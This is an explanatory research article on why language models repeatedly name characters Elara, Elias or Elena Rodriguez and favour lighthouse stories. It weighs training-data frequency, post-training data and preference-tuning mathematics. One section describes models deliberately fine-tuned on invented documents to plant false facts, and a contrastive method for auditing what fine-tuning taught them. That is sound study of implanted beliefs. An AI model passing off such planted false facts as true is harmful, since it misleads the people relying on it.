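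Isolde is not among the most common names in either of the large story collections. It may be a new default name, or models may have often used it all along when asked for a fantasy heroine. Running the same request on the older models would show which explanation is right.

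## Are the favoured names common in the training data?

The simplest explanation for the default names is that they are common in the text the models learned from. In *Gemini cannot come up with unique name for characters*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained about getting "hundreds of Lyra's and Elara's". A reply suggested that Gemini may use common names because its training data comes from public sources.

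If this is right, the default names should be among the more common ones in the training text, and a model should use them about as often as they appear there. Outsiders can check this for OLMo 3 because its training data is public. Hamilton and Mimno did so by searching several collections of text for the 11 words most typical of generated stories.

### From novels to post-training data

The published fiction is CONLIT, the set of 2,700 novels mentioned earlier, which covers 12 genres and about 287 million words. The other collections are the web text used to train OLMo 3's base model and the examples used in its post-training.

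Most of these web pages and training examples are not stories, so Hamilton and Mimno had to pick out the fiction. They had a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, label 200,000 passages from the web text as fiction or not, then used the labels to train a FastText classifier, a much faster program that sorts text by the words in it.

The table gives occurrences per million words for seven of the 11 words. It also includes the rates in the stories that OLMo itself wrote:

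| Word | Novels | Web fiction | OLMo 3's post-training stories | Stories by OLMo 7B Thinking | Stories by all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |
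| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 96 |

Elias is about 600 times as frequent in the generated stories as in web fiction, and 46 times as frequent as in the post-training stories. If the post-training stories are about as long as the generated ones, and those with an Elias use the name about as often, only around 0.6% of them have a character named Elias, compared with 26.5% of the generated stories.

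The classifier's mistakes cannot explain a gap this large. In a test on 400 passages, half of them fiction, the classifier found 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else. That share is probably higher on the web, where fiction is a small minority. Even if only a tenth of the selected web text were fiction, and every Elias came from that tenth, the name's rate in fiction would be 40 per million words. Elias is even rarer in the novels, which needed no classifier.

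OLMo's stories alone give a better comparison than the total for all four models, because the other three were not trained on OLMo's data. The name Elara appears 61 times as often in OLMo's stories as in the stories used for its post-training, Elias 17 times as often and Mara four times as often. These ratios are smaller than most of the others, but still far from the 1 that simple copying would produce.

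In web fiction, Mara is the most common of the three names, followed by Elias and then Elara. The order is reversed in both the post-training stories and OLMo's output. Two rankings of three names match by chance one time in six, but the match still suggests that the post-training stories helped determine which name OLMo uses most. They don't explain why OLMo uses it so often, since Elara is twice as common as Elias in those stories but seven times as common in the output.

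For places and occupations, even the order of frequency differs between the training data and OLMo's stories. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, but OLMo writes "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor". "Conductor" and "lighthouse" have similar rates in novels, web fiction and post-training stories, yet OLMo writes "lighthouse" about 2,000 times as often as "conductor". A word's overall frequency alone can't explain such a large difference.

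### Which datasets contain the words?

The classifier found 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, and about 3,053 of them contain at least one of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno also give the numbers by training stage, which add up to 3,010:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
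| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Three-quarters of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from datasets based on it. Only 2.6% of those stories contain one of the words. The highest shares are in much smaller datasets: 20.4% of the 1,650 stories in IF_multi_constraints, 13.8% of the 341 in UltraFeedback (answers with AI judgments), and 22.8% of the 101 in a version of WildGuardMix (safety examples). But two other small datasets, with 1,751 and 895 stories, have shares of 1.9% and 1.8%, lower than the WildChat figure.

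Hamilton and Mimno write in their abstract that the words occur in preference data "likely to have been used by all current models". The shares are higher in the DPO and RL data, but the SFT data contains more than twice as many of these stories as the other two stages together. Counts can't show whether a few hundred examples in the later stages matter more than 2,000 in the first, because that depends on how each stage uses them.

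The counts by stage have other limits:

- Some of the stories only happen to mention a mayor or a baker. Up to 1.4% of the human-written Reddit stories contain one of the 11 words, so almost half of the 3.0% in the SFT data could be ordinary fiction. If the same background rate applies to all the post-training stories, the number with an unusual connection to the generated ones is closer to 2,000 than to 3,053.
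- For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs give the model no reason to favour them.
- In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a word in the stored data may come from a prompt, which the model reads but does not learn to imitate.

### The names of real people

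Perhaps the models favour names that are popular with parents, whatever their frequency in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with official name records. These are the five most frequent names in each language, in order:

| Language | Generated stories | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| English | Elara, Tiber, Leo, Elias, Maya | Jacob, Michael, Ethan, Emma, Isabella |
| Spanish | Leo, Elara, Elias, Luna, Ana | María, José, Juan, Francisco, Antonio |
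| French | Léo, Elara, Léa, Elias, Lila | Léo, Gabriel, Raphaël, Louis, Louise |
| German | Elias, Elara, Lina, Lena, Leo | Sophie, Marie, Charlotte, Maria, Emilia |

More names than the French Léo match if the comparison covers the 100 most popular names in each record. The top 100 lists include four of the five German names, two of the French names and the Spanish name Ana, but none of the five English names.

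Some of the records are more suitable than others. The American records cover babies born in 2008, and Leo and Elias have since become more popular in the United States. The Spanish figures count people of all ages, which favours older names such as Francisco. The French figures are for births in 2020, and the German ones cover only newborns in Berlin in 2023.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues avoided some of these problems by also looking for each character's first name in longer lists, including American names from 1880 to 2008. Only 52% of the named characters in the English stories had a name on the American list. The figures were 65% for Spanish, 76% for French and 43% for German, but they are not comparable because some lists are more complete than others. Many of the characters therefore have names that are rare or unknown among real people, and popularity with parents cannot explain why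 models use those names.

### Frequency after a request for a story

These counts don't rule out a more careful version of the frequency explanation. A model's name probabilities depend on the preceding text, which in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment was a bare request such as "write a story", so the relevant frequency is how often Elias appears in answers to that kind of request.

The overall frequency of a name is an average over all kinds of request. If P(r) is the share of stories that answer a request of kind *r*, then

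P(Elias) = Σ P(r) × P(Elias | r)

where P(Elias | r) is the share of those answers that contain an Elias. If bare requests are rare, the name can be very common after them and still be rare overall. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories answer a bare request, and that 265 of these have an Elias. Even if no other story used the name, a model that copied the frequencies perfectly would put an Elias in 26.5% of its answers to a bare request. Yet only 0.3% of all the stories would contain one.

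Much of the post-training fiction does seem to answer other kinds of request. Hamilton and Mimno sorted the stories into ten topics and found a great deal of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Someone who asks for a story about an existing cartoon has already chosen the characters. Such stories make Elias less frequent overall, but they don't train the model to name a hero when the user has no preference.

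Voss's prompts for software developers and spaceship pilots show how much a model's choice of names depends on the request. An anonymous website, *Elias & Clara*, reports a similar contrast in love stories. When asked to name the lead in a literary love story, models mostly chose classic characters. Romeo was named by 23 models and Elizabeth by 19. When asked to write a love story, the models used Elias in 30% of 43 stories and Clara in 23%. The experiment is small and informal, but it suggests that the most famous names in the training data are not necessarily the likely ones for a new character.

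Conditional frequency would also help explain the puzzle of the lighthouse and the conductor. The two words could be equally common in the post-training stories overall, with most of the lighthouses in answers to vague requests and most of the conductors in stories about trains or orchestras.

Simple copying is very unlikely to explain all of the repetition. At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3% of the generated stories. For copying alone to produce that percentage, the post-training data could contain at most about 3,460 answers to bare requests, and these would have to include all 3,053 stories with one of the words. However, Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were spread across many topics, including fan fiction and toilet humour, although they were most concentrated in generic fiction. Judging by its name, one of the datasets with the highest shares also consists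 of instructions with several constraints rather than bare requests.

Hamilton and Mimno did not separate the stories by type of request, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be measured without training a model, by selecting the post-training stories whose prompts specify no subject, setting or character and counting the names in them. If Elara appeared in 20% of those stories, post-training would have to amplify the name only slightly to make it OLMo's default. If she appeared in 1%, even the more careful version of the frequency explanation would explain very little.

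The web text used to train a base model contains few passages in which someone asks for a story without giving a subject and gets a story in reply. The probabilities the model assigns to names after such a request may therefore depend on a small and unusual part of the web, such as school worksheets and published chatbot conversations. The average rate of 4.0 for Elias in web fiction is weak evidence of how common the name is on those pages.

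### Possible sources of individual names

Other explanations trace a single name to a particular body of text. Guillaume Laforge noticed recurring names in stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and looked for them in science-fiction data on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. According to Brzozowski and Chung, he found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions.

This is an actual count in the right genre. But 26 descriptions are a tiny amount of text compared with the billions of documents used to train a modern model, and their presence on Kaggle does not show that developers gave them any special weight. Precedents for a name like this are also easy to find, such as Anthony Trollope's 1858 novel *Doctor Thorne*.

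Laforge did not report the full name Aris Thorne, which Gemini 2.5 Flash used in 93% of its answers. Brzozowski and Chung consider that percentage consistent with Laforge's explanation, but also a sign that something more than frequency is involved. Both can be true, because the training text may have made Thorne a likely surname for a scientist, and a later stage of training may have made Aris Thorne almost the only option.

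Read Max guessed that the name Elara Voss came from game characters such as Lilian Voss and Elara Dorne. The full name has no precedent in books, so a model must have assembled it from parts, and characters who each have one part of it are plausible sources. Two people who examined Google's Gemma also found that its internal features for character names, science fiction and fantasy were linked to a feature for text about *World of Warcraft*. This is better evidence than a resemblance between names, but it shows only an association, because nobody removed the game text to see whether Gemma would stop using the name.

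Hamilton and Mimno's counts weaken the idea that game wikis made Elara common in the training data. In OLMo 3's web data, the name occurs only 0.4 times per million words in the non-fiction and 1.2 times in the fiction. Hamilton and Mimno did not count Voss, so that surname could still come from the games.

Laura Wattenberg, who made Elara the Name of the Year, has an explanation based on sound. *Elias & Clara* reports her view that modern taste favours names with "no bumps, stops or hisses", made up mostly of vowels and the consonants L, M, N and R. This describes Elara, Mara, Mira, Lila, Lena and Clara well, and it is the only one of these explanations that covers a whole group of names. It fits other defaults less well, since Elias and Voss end in a hiss, and Tiber and Marcus Chen do not fit the pattern at all. Many of the women's names end in -a, but so do 39% of modern girls' names.

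Sound also cannot explain why models use Elara rather than hundreds of other smooth names or, as Brzozowski and Chung point out, why certain names appear together. It may still have an indirect influence, because writers who like such names put them into the training text, and judges who like them may give higher marks to stories that contain them.

*Elias & Clara* also suggests literary sources. José Rizal's novel *Noli Me Tángere* has an Elías and a María Clara, and a young adult novel from 2015 has an Elias and a Clara among lighthouse keepers. These are the weakest of the proposals, because one could find almost any pair of ordinary names in some book, and the website gives no evidence that these novels influenced models more than others did.

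### Are lighthouse stories the safe choice?

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that a model may write lighthouse stories because it avoids riskier material. Many of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data involve copyrighted characters, and several of the ten topics often include adult content or inappropriate humour. OLMo does not typically write such material. If it learned to avoid it during post-training, a gentle story about a lighthouse keeper would be one of the safer examples left to imitate.

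They present this as speculation and leave testing it to future work. Gizmodo's report gives it more prominence and also states that "Elias the lighthouse keeper" appears in two-thirds of the stories. In fact, two-thirds of the stories contain at least one of those three words, and only 26.5% contain the name Elias.

The conjecture fits the mood of the stories, with their villages, bakers and clockmakers. It also fits the high share of the 11 words in WildGuardMix, the set of safety examples, although that share (22.8%) is only 23 of 101 stories.

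But avoiding risky stories would not be enough to produce the repetition. Stories with one of the 11 words make up just under 4% of the post-training fiction. To raise that share to 88.3% only by avoiding stories, a model would have to avoid about 96% of them, including nearly every harmless one without any of the 11 words. Something else would still have to make the model favour some harmless stories over others.

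The conjecture is weaker still for names. A keeper called Walter is as safe as one called Elias, and the four models have different favourite names even though their developers presumably want to avoid the same risks. Copyright also cannot explain the missing Romeos in *Elias & Clara*, because Shakespeare's characters are in the public domain. Models may instead have learned to invent characters when asked for a story.

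The existing DPO data would be enough for a first test. If preference tuning steers OLMo away from risky stories, the rejected answers should contain more adult content and copyrighted characters than the preferred ones, and fewer lighthouses. Finding no difference would rule out one way the model could have learned the habit.

A proper test would require retraining. Researchers could repeat OLMo 3's post-training from the base model, with neutral replacements for the examples and judgments that discourage adult content or the use of copyrighted characters. They would leave all the stories in place. If the conjecture is correct, this model should write far fewer lighthouse stories than one that received the normal training. The relevant judgments would be hard to identify, since a judge may prefer a cleaner story for several reasons.

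The researchers could also repeat the training without the 3,053 stories that contain the 11 words, and compare the result with a control that leaves out the same number of other stories. They would need to measure collision probability as well as the 11 words, because another name could replace Elara as the default. If the new name were just as dominant, the 3,053 stories would explain which name OLMo uses most but not why it relies so heavily on one. Replacing "Elara" with "Judith" throughout the post-training data would test more directly whether frequency in these stories determines the favourite name. If it does, OLMo should start writing about Judith.

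## What do small, machine-written story collections show?

Retraining OLMo 3 would be expensive, but researchers have trained many smaller models (*students*) on text written by another language model (the *teacher*). Because this text is narrow in range and open to inspection, a student's output is fairly easy to compare with its training data. In these cases, frequency in the training data does explain much of the repetition.

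### TinyStories

In 2023, models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could rarely write more than a few coherent words. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, asked whether the models were too small or their training text too broad. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would know, and trained new models on these stories alone. Even those with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote several consistent paragraphs.

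The main difficulty was getting varied stories. Eldan and Li report that the teacher models' stories were "very repetitive" even at a high temperature. Raising the temperature does not change which opening or name is most likely.

Eldan and Li therefore put the randomness into the prompt. They collected about 1,500 simple words and, for each story, randomly chose a verb, a noun and an adjective that the story had to contain. They also randomly chose features, such as a plot twist or a bad ending. If the list had 500 words of each kind, there would be 125 million possible combinations.

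One prompt required a story to use the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", include some dialogue and have a bad ending. In GPT-3.5's story, the roof of an ancient house falls on a child's decorations during a storm. The prompt didn't specify an opening or a name, but the story begins "Once upon a time" and the child is called Lily. The next example in Eldan and Li's paper is about another Lily, who builds a sandcastle with her friend Timmy.

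In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) later counted the four-word phrases in a tenth of the dataset. They found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, "a little girl named" in 16.5% and "a little boy named" in 5.8%. They left out phrases that largely overlap with a more frequent one, which probably explains why "little girl named Lily" is missing from their list. The percentages therefore don't show how often the little girl is Lily. Counting the names that follow "a little girl named", both in the dataset and in stories by models trained on it, would show how dominant Lily is and whether the name is more common in the models' stories than in the dataset.

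Eldan and Li tested their models for repetition and concluded that the stories were "genuinely novel and diverse". They took 100 stories from the training data, kept roughly the first 40% of each and had the models write new endings. Most of the endings were very different from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. This is good evidence that the models were not copying whole passages. But the first 40% of a story usually includes the main characters' names, so the test could not detect whether the models keep choosing the same ones.

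TinyStories may be useful because it is repetitive. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) used the same kind of prompt to make a new version of TinyStories with Llama 3.1 8B, and another version with vocabulary for college-educated adults. All three collections have far fewer different word sequences than web text of the same length. Small models trained on these collections wrote almost as coherently as their training data, while models trained on web text wrote much less coherently than the web text itself.

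The adult version worked about as well as the children's version, so simple vocabulary was not the reason. The comparison with web text does not isolate the effect of repetition, because web text also differs from the stories in genre and quality. Still, it suggests that small models learn recurring patterns particularly well, and a name that appears in many stories is one such pattern.

### SimpleStories and its list of names

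Researchers who study how neural networks work internally have used TinyStories widely. The announcement of its intended replacement, *SimpleStories*, quotes a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, as complaining that TinyStories is "very formulaic". Finke and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to make SimpleStories, which contains about two million stories in English and another two million in Japanese.

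Their prompts leave fewer choices to the teacher because each one sets a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature. In the published example, these are responsibility, secret societies, a lyric style and inner monologue. The lists allow about 1.8 million combinations, almost as many as there are English stories. Half of the prompts also specify a point of grammar, and one-third specify a type of author, such as a pedant or a hopeless romantic.

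Each story should also begin with a word of a given part of speech and first letter, such as a noun starting with "p". This rules out "Once upon a time" for most stories and makes them differ from the first word onward. The model writes several stories per request, 12 in the published example, with an instruction not to start any two the same way. Because the stories are in one text, the model can avoid repeating earlier ones, which it can't do across separate requests.

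For names, the prompt tells the model to leave the characters unnamed or choose from a list. These are some of the most frequent four-word phrases in the two datasets:

| TinyStories | Share of stories | SimpleStories | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| once upon a time | 59.38% | took a deep breath | 7.49% |
| there was a little | 28.24% | the sun began to | 4.95% |
| a little girl named | 16.52% | a girl named mia | 2.97% |
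| from that day on | 9.73% | a boy named leo | 2.71% |
| a little boy named | 5.79% | a boy named samuel | 2.20% |

The improvement is large, especially since the new stories are longer (225 words on average, compared with 175), which gives any phrase more chances to appear. But three of the 20 most frequent phrases contain a specific name. If the sample is typical, about 60,000 English stories include the words "a girl named Mia", not counting those that introduce a Mia in some other way.

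The list of names limits the teacher's choices but doesn't make them equally likely. Finke and colleagues set the topic and first letter themselves, but let GPT-4o-mini pick the name according to its own probabilities. Their sampling method may have made the choice more uneven, because it drew each token only from the most probable candidates that together had 90% of the probability. The least likely names on the list may therefore never have been chosen. Choosing one name from the list at random for each prompt would have avoided both problems.

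A short list of names would produce some repetition even if the teacher used every name equally often. But the list alone is unlikely to explain Leo's rank, because Mozo Quesada and colleagues supplied no names and still found Leo among the five most frequent in all four languages.

*TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) instead replaces the names in existing text. A language model is instructed to exchange each personal name for one with the same first letter from a fixed list of 26 male and 26 female names. The aim is to simplify the text, and using this method to reduce name concentration would make it worse.

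For example, Elara, Elena and Emma would all become Emma. If one name belongs to *a* characters and another to *b*, merging them adds 2*ab* to the sum in the collision probability, so merging can never reduce that sum. In GPT-5.4 Nano's stories, the 19 Miras and nine Maras would become 28 Madisons, raising their contribution to the sum from 414 to 756.

### Stock phrases in the weights

Finke and colleagues also looked for the effect of the data inside two models, one trained on each dataset. Each model has a single layer and about 8 million parameters. This design lets researchers calculate directly from the weights how strongly each token favours each possible next token, if they ignore the influence of earlier words. The calculation gives a table of about 10 million entries, most of them close to zero.

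In the TinyStories model, the strongest entry leads from the marker that opens a text to the word "once". The step from "once" to "upon" ranks 70th. About a tenth of the top 100 entries connect two whole words, and most of the others join pieces of one word, such as "creat" and "ions". In the SimpleStories model, almost all the top entries involve word pieces, and "want to" is the only pair of whole words among the examples that Finke and colleagues print.

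A phrase the teacher overused can therefore be one of the strongest connections in the student. The printed examples include no names, but the same table has an entry for "named" followed by "Lily". Comparing that entry with those for other girls' names would show how strongly the weights favour "Lily".

### Recovering Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The student models discussed so far learned everything from the teacher's stories. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied models that already had broad training and were then trained on a small amount of text from Claude. They wanted to find out what someone had taught a model without looking at its weights or training data.

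Their test cases were 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents containing false facts. The documents covered five unrelated subjects: cake baking, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, comments in computer code, a vote on abortion in Kansas, and Roman concrete. For each subject, those researchers had fine-tuned four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

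The method has three parts:

- It leaves out the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model continues raw text instead of answering a user.
- It supplies almost no opening. The five versions are an empty text and the words "The", "In", "A" and "It", with ten samples for each.
- It compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and raises the probability of tokens that fine-tuning made more likely.

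The last step recalculates the probability of every candidate for the next token. If p(tuned) and p(original) are the probabilities from the two models, the new score is

log p(new) = (1 + β) log p(tuned) − β log p(original) + constant

where β sets the strength of the contrast. Brzozowski and colleagues used β = 1, which makes the new probability proportional to p(tuned)² / p(original). Suppose that the fine-tuned model gives "Elena" a probability of 10% and "the" 20%, while the original gives them 0.1% and 20%. Before the adjustment, "the" is twice as likely as "Elena". Afterwards, "Elena" is 50 times as likely as "the". To keep out nonsense, the method considers only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the fine-tuned model's first choice.

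The outputs reproduced many of the false facts, including exact vote counts and oven temperatures. They also repeated the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez, which nobody had meant to teach the models. They gave it to a cake researcher, the chair of a drug committee, a chief technology officer, a political analyst and a chemist studying ancient concrete. Earlier Claude models had used this name for experts by default, before Elena Vasquez, and the discovery of this pattern led to the wider survey of names by Brzozowski and Chung.

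Brzozowski and colleagues then searched the training documents for her name. The outputs are 50 texts from each of the four models:

| Subject | Training documents with Elena Rodriguez | Outputs with Elena Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For the first four subjects, the name is about as common in the outputs as in the documents, or less common. The drop is largest for Roman concrete, perhaps because another invented scientist, Dr. Marina Castelletti, fills the role instead. The people who designed those documents deliberately included her, and she appears in 98.9% of them and in none of the documents on other subjects.

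Cake baking is an exception. If the count is correct, the models used a name in half of their texts that appeared in only one document in 200, which simple copying cannot explain. Brzozowski and colleagues instead suspect a mismatch in the data. Claude drafted the documents and then produced altered versions, and the published records do not show which Claude version wrote each set of drafts. The name may have entered at a stage that the search did not cover. This explanation is more plausible because the same four models and method produced no comparable increase for the other subjects, but the published files cannot confirm it.

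The outputs also showed other habits of the teacher. A Dr. Michael Chen appeared in two of the subjects, and the figure 47% appeared in three unrelated ones. Brzozowski and colleagues had another language model describe each fine-tuned model's training data from its outputs. It labeled the data synthetic or fabricated in six of the 20 descriptions, in some cases because the same person appeared as an authority in so many fields.

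The name Elena Rodriguez almost certainly came from Claude's documents, because models from three companies picked it up after training on them. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often the models would use the name in normal conversation, because the method's contrast deliberately amplifies what fine-tuning changed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the contrast raised the average score for recovering the false facts from 1.82 to 3.49 out of 5. The texts also stayed close to the subjects of the training documents, so they don't show whether the models would give the name to the heroine of an unrelated story.

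### Why did the teachers have these names?

A student model can inherit its teacher's default names through ordinary next-token training. In the four consistent cases, the name appeared in a quarter to a half of the training documents, and the students used it at 0.3 to 1.0 times that rate. By contrast, OLMo uses Elara 61 times as often as the post-training stories that Hamilton and Mimno searched. Copying on the scale of these experiments therefore explains how a dominant name passes from one model to another, but not how a rare name becomes dominant.

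Lily is a common English name, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have learned from children's books and websites that a little girl in a story is often called Lily. It is harder to imagine a similar source for Claude's preference for Elena Rodriguez as an expert on both cakes and concrete. The training data of all these teacher models is private, so outsiders cannot count the names in it as they did for OLMo.

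A teacher model may also have learned a name from an earlier model's output, but that does not explain why the first model to overuse the name did so. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude had all gone through preference tuning before they wrote these texts, so the texts cannot show whether the overused names were already dominant in the base models or became so afterwards.

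## How could preference tuning narrow the choice of a name?

Preference tuning could make a rare name dominant, because it can turn a slight preference among judges into a very large difference in probability. The formulas behind this are well established, but it is less clear whether their assumptions hold for a character's name, which is a tiny part of the story a judge scores.

### The objective and its optimum

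Suppose that a model has to produce one name and nothing else. Let p_ref(i) be the probability of name *i* in the reference model, p(i) its probability after tuning, and R(i) its reward. The usual objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(i) R(i) − β Σ p(i) log( p(i) / p_ref(i) )

The first sum is the *expected reward*, the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the tuned probabilities have moved from those of the reference model and is zero if they haven't changed. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithms are natural.

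At the optimum, moving a little probability from one name to another cannot improve the total. This means that R(i) − β log(p(i)/p_ref(i)) must have the same value for every name. Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = p_ref(i) exp(R(i)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators for all names, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same formula holds for whole stories if *i* stands for a complete text. DPO has the same optimum.

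For example, suppose that a name has a probability of 1% in the reference model, that its reward is 0.2 higher than that of every other name, and that β is 0.05. Its probability is multiplied by exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55. The numerators are then 0.55 for this name and 0.99 for all the others together, so its final probability is 0.55/1.54, or about 36%. The result depends heavily on β:

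| β | Multiplier before normalising | Final probability of the 1% name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.025 | 2,981 | 97% |

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). A reward advantage of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a probability of only 55%. Judges who only slightly preferred stories with a certain name could make that name the most common one, even if it had been rare before.

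Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe the same amplification for opinions, in which a slight majority among the judges can become a strong preference in the model. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. The models' answers to neutral prompts increasingly favoured that side, even on topics left out of the training. In most of these runs the training signal always favoured the same side, so the results are better evidence that a one-sided preference spreads to new topics than that a 55% majority is enough to create one.

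### Typicality bias

The example assumes that judges like the name Elias in particular. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest a more general preference called *typicality bias*, the tendency of judges to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and more readily believe text that is easy to process.

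Zhang and colleagues use the log probability of a text under a base model as a measure of its familiarity. They treat the reward as the true quality of the answer plus a bonus for familiarity:

R(i) = R_true(i) + α log p_ref(i)

Here α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes exp(α log p_ref(i) / β), which equals p_ref(i) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains p_ref(i) once, so the result is proportional to

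p_ref(i)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(i)/β)

If all the names are equally good, the last factor is the same for each of them, and tuning simply raises the original probabilities to a power. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the power is 5. The table shows what this does to five names with invented probabilities:

| Name | Reference model | Power 2 | Power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 30% | 40% | 64% |
| Thomas | 25% | 28% | 26% |
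| Henrik | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Walter | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Ruth | 10% | 4% | 0.3% |

Raising the names' probabilities to the power of 5 has the same effect as sampling them from the reference model at a temperature of 0.2, but the tuned model produces this effect at a temperature of 1. The effective number of names falls from 4.4 to 2.1, even though no judge prefers any name for its own sake.

Typicality bias can make the reference model's most likely name even more likely, but it never changes the order of the names. If the reference model is unlikely to call a keeper Elias, this bias will make the name even rarer.

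Hamilton and Mimno's word counts for OLMo allow a rough check. In the post-training stories, Elara is about twice as frequent as Elias and five times as frequent as Mara. In the stories OLMo wrote, Elara is 7.4 times as frequent as Elias and 78 times as frequent as Mara. Raising the training ratios to the power 2.7 gives about 7 and 76, so a single power fits all three names well. But raising frequencies to a positive power cannot change their order, so it cannot fit "mayor" and "lighthouse", which change order between the training stories and OLMo's output. The check also uses overall frequencies as a substitute for the frequencies after a bare request.

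### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* measures α with HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. They computed each answer's average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used a regression to estimate how well the difference in this average within a pair predicted which answer people had found more helpful.

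The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of having the higher helpfulness rating. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence of a bias because the pairs were not matched for quality, and a clear, fluent answer may be both better and more probable. The HelpSteer test has a milder version of the same problem, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness.

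The unit in which Zhang and colleagues measured α matters a lot for names. Their formula multiplies α by the log probability of the whole answer, but they estimated α for the average log probability per token. A single word, such as a name, has little influence on that average in a long text.

Hamilton and Mimno's stories have about 640 words, or roughly 850 tokens. Replacing a name that has a 10% probability with one that has a 30% probability raises a story's total log probability by log 3, or 1.1, but raises the average per token by only 0.0013. With α = 0.57, the reward increases by 0.0007. At β = 0.05, tuning would then increase the ratio of the common name's probability to the rarer one's by 1.5%.

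If the answer is only a three-token name, the same replacement increases the reward by 0.21, and the lead becomes 65 times as large. This is equivalent to raising the lead to the power 4.8, compared with 1.01 in the long story. Applying an estimate of α from ordinary answers to such short ones is a considerable extrapolation, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact value. Typicality bias could easily narrow the answers to requests like Voss's, which asked only for a name, but its direct effect on a name in a long story is close to zero.

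It could still have a large effect on which stories a model writes. Two stories that differ by 0.4 in average log probability per token would differ by 0.23 in reward. If they were equally likely before tuning, the more predictable one would be about 95 times as likely as the other afterwards. Names common in predictable stories would become more common too.

This assumes that judges of fiction have the same bias as the people who rated HelpSteer. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested model judges on short stories from ten prompts. Two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other. Nik Khah and Bahreini then measured how the judges' preferences depended on the stories' predictability, with length held fixed.

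For an average pair, which differed by about 0.4 per token, OLMo-2's judges favoured the more predictable story by 2 to 3 percentage points, whereas an α of 0.57 would imply almost 6. Zephyr's judges showed at most a slight preference for the less predictable story. Preference tuning did not detectably increase how strongly either family's judges favoured predictable stories, even though the tuned models' own stories had become more predictable.

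These judges were small language models, not people or the reward models that developers use in training, so human judges of fiction may still have a typicality bias. But the results make it risky to assume that a bias measured on helpfulness ratings also applies to stories.

### Is the best solution already narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the standard objective often has a narrow optimum even without biased judges. A model could therefore collapse because training worked perfectly. Their argument compares two answers, which makes Z cancel out:

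log( p(1)/p(2) ) = log( p_ref(1)/p_ref(2) ) + ( R(1) − R(2) ) / β

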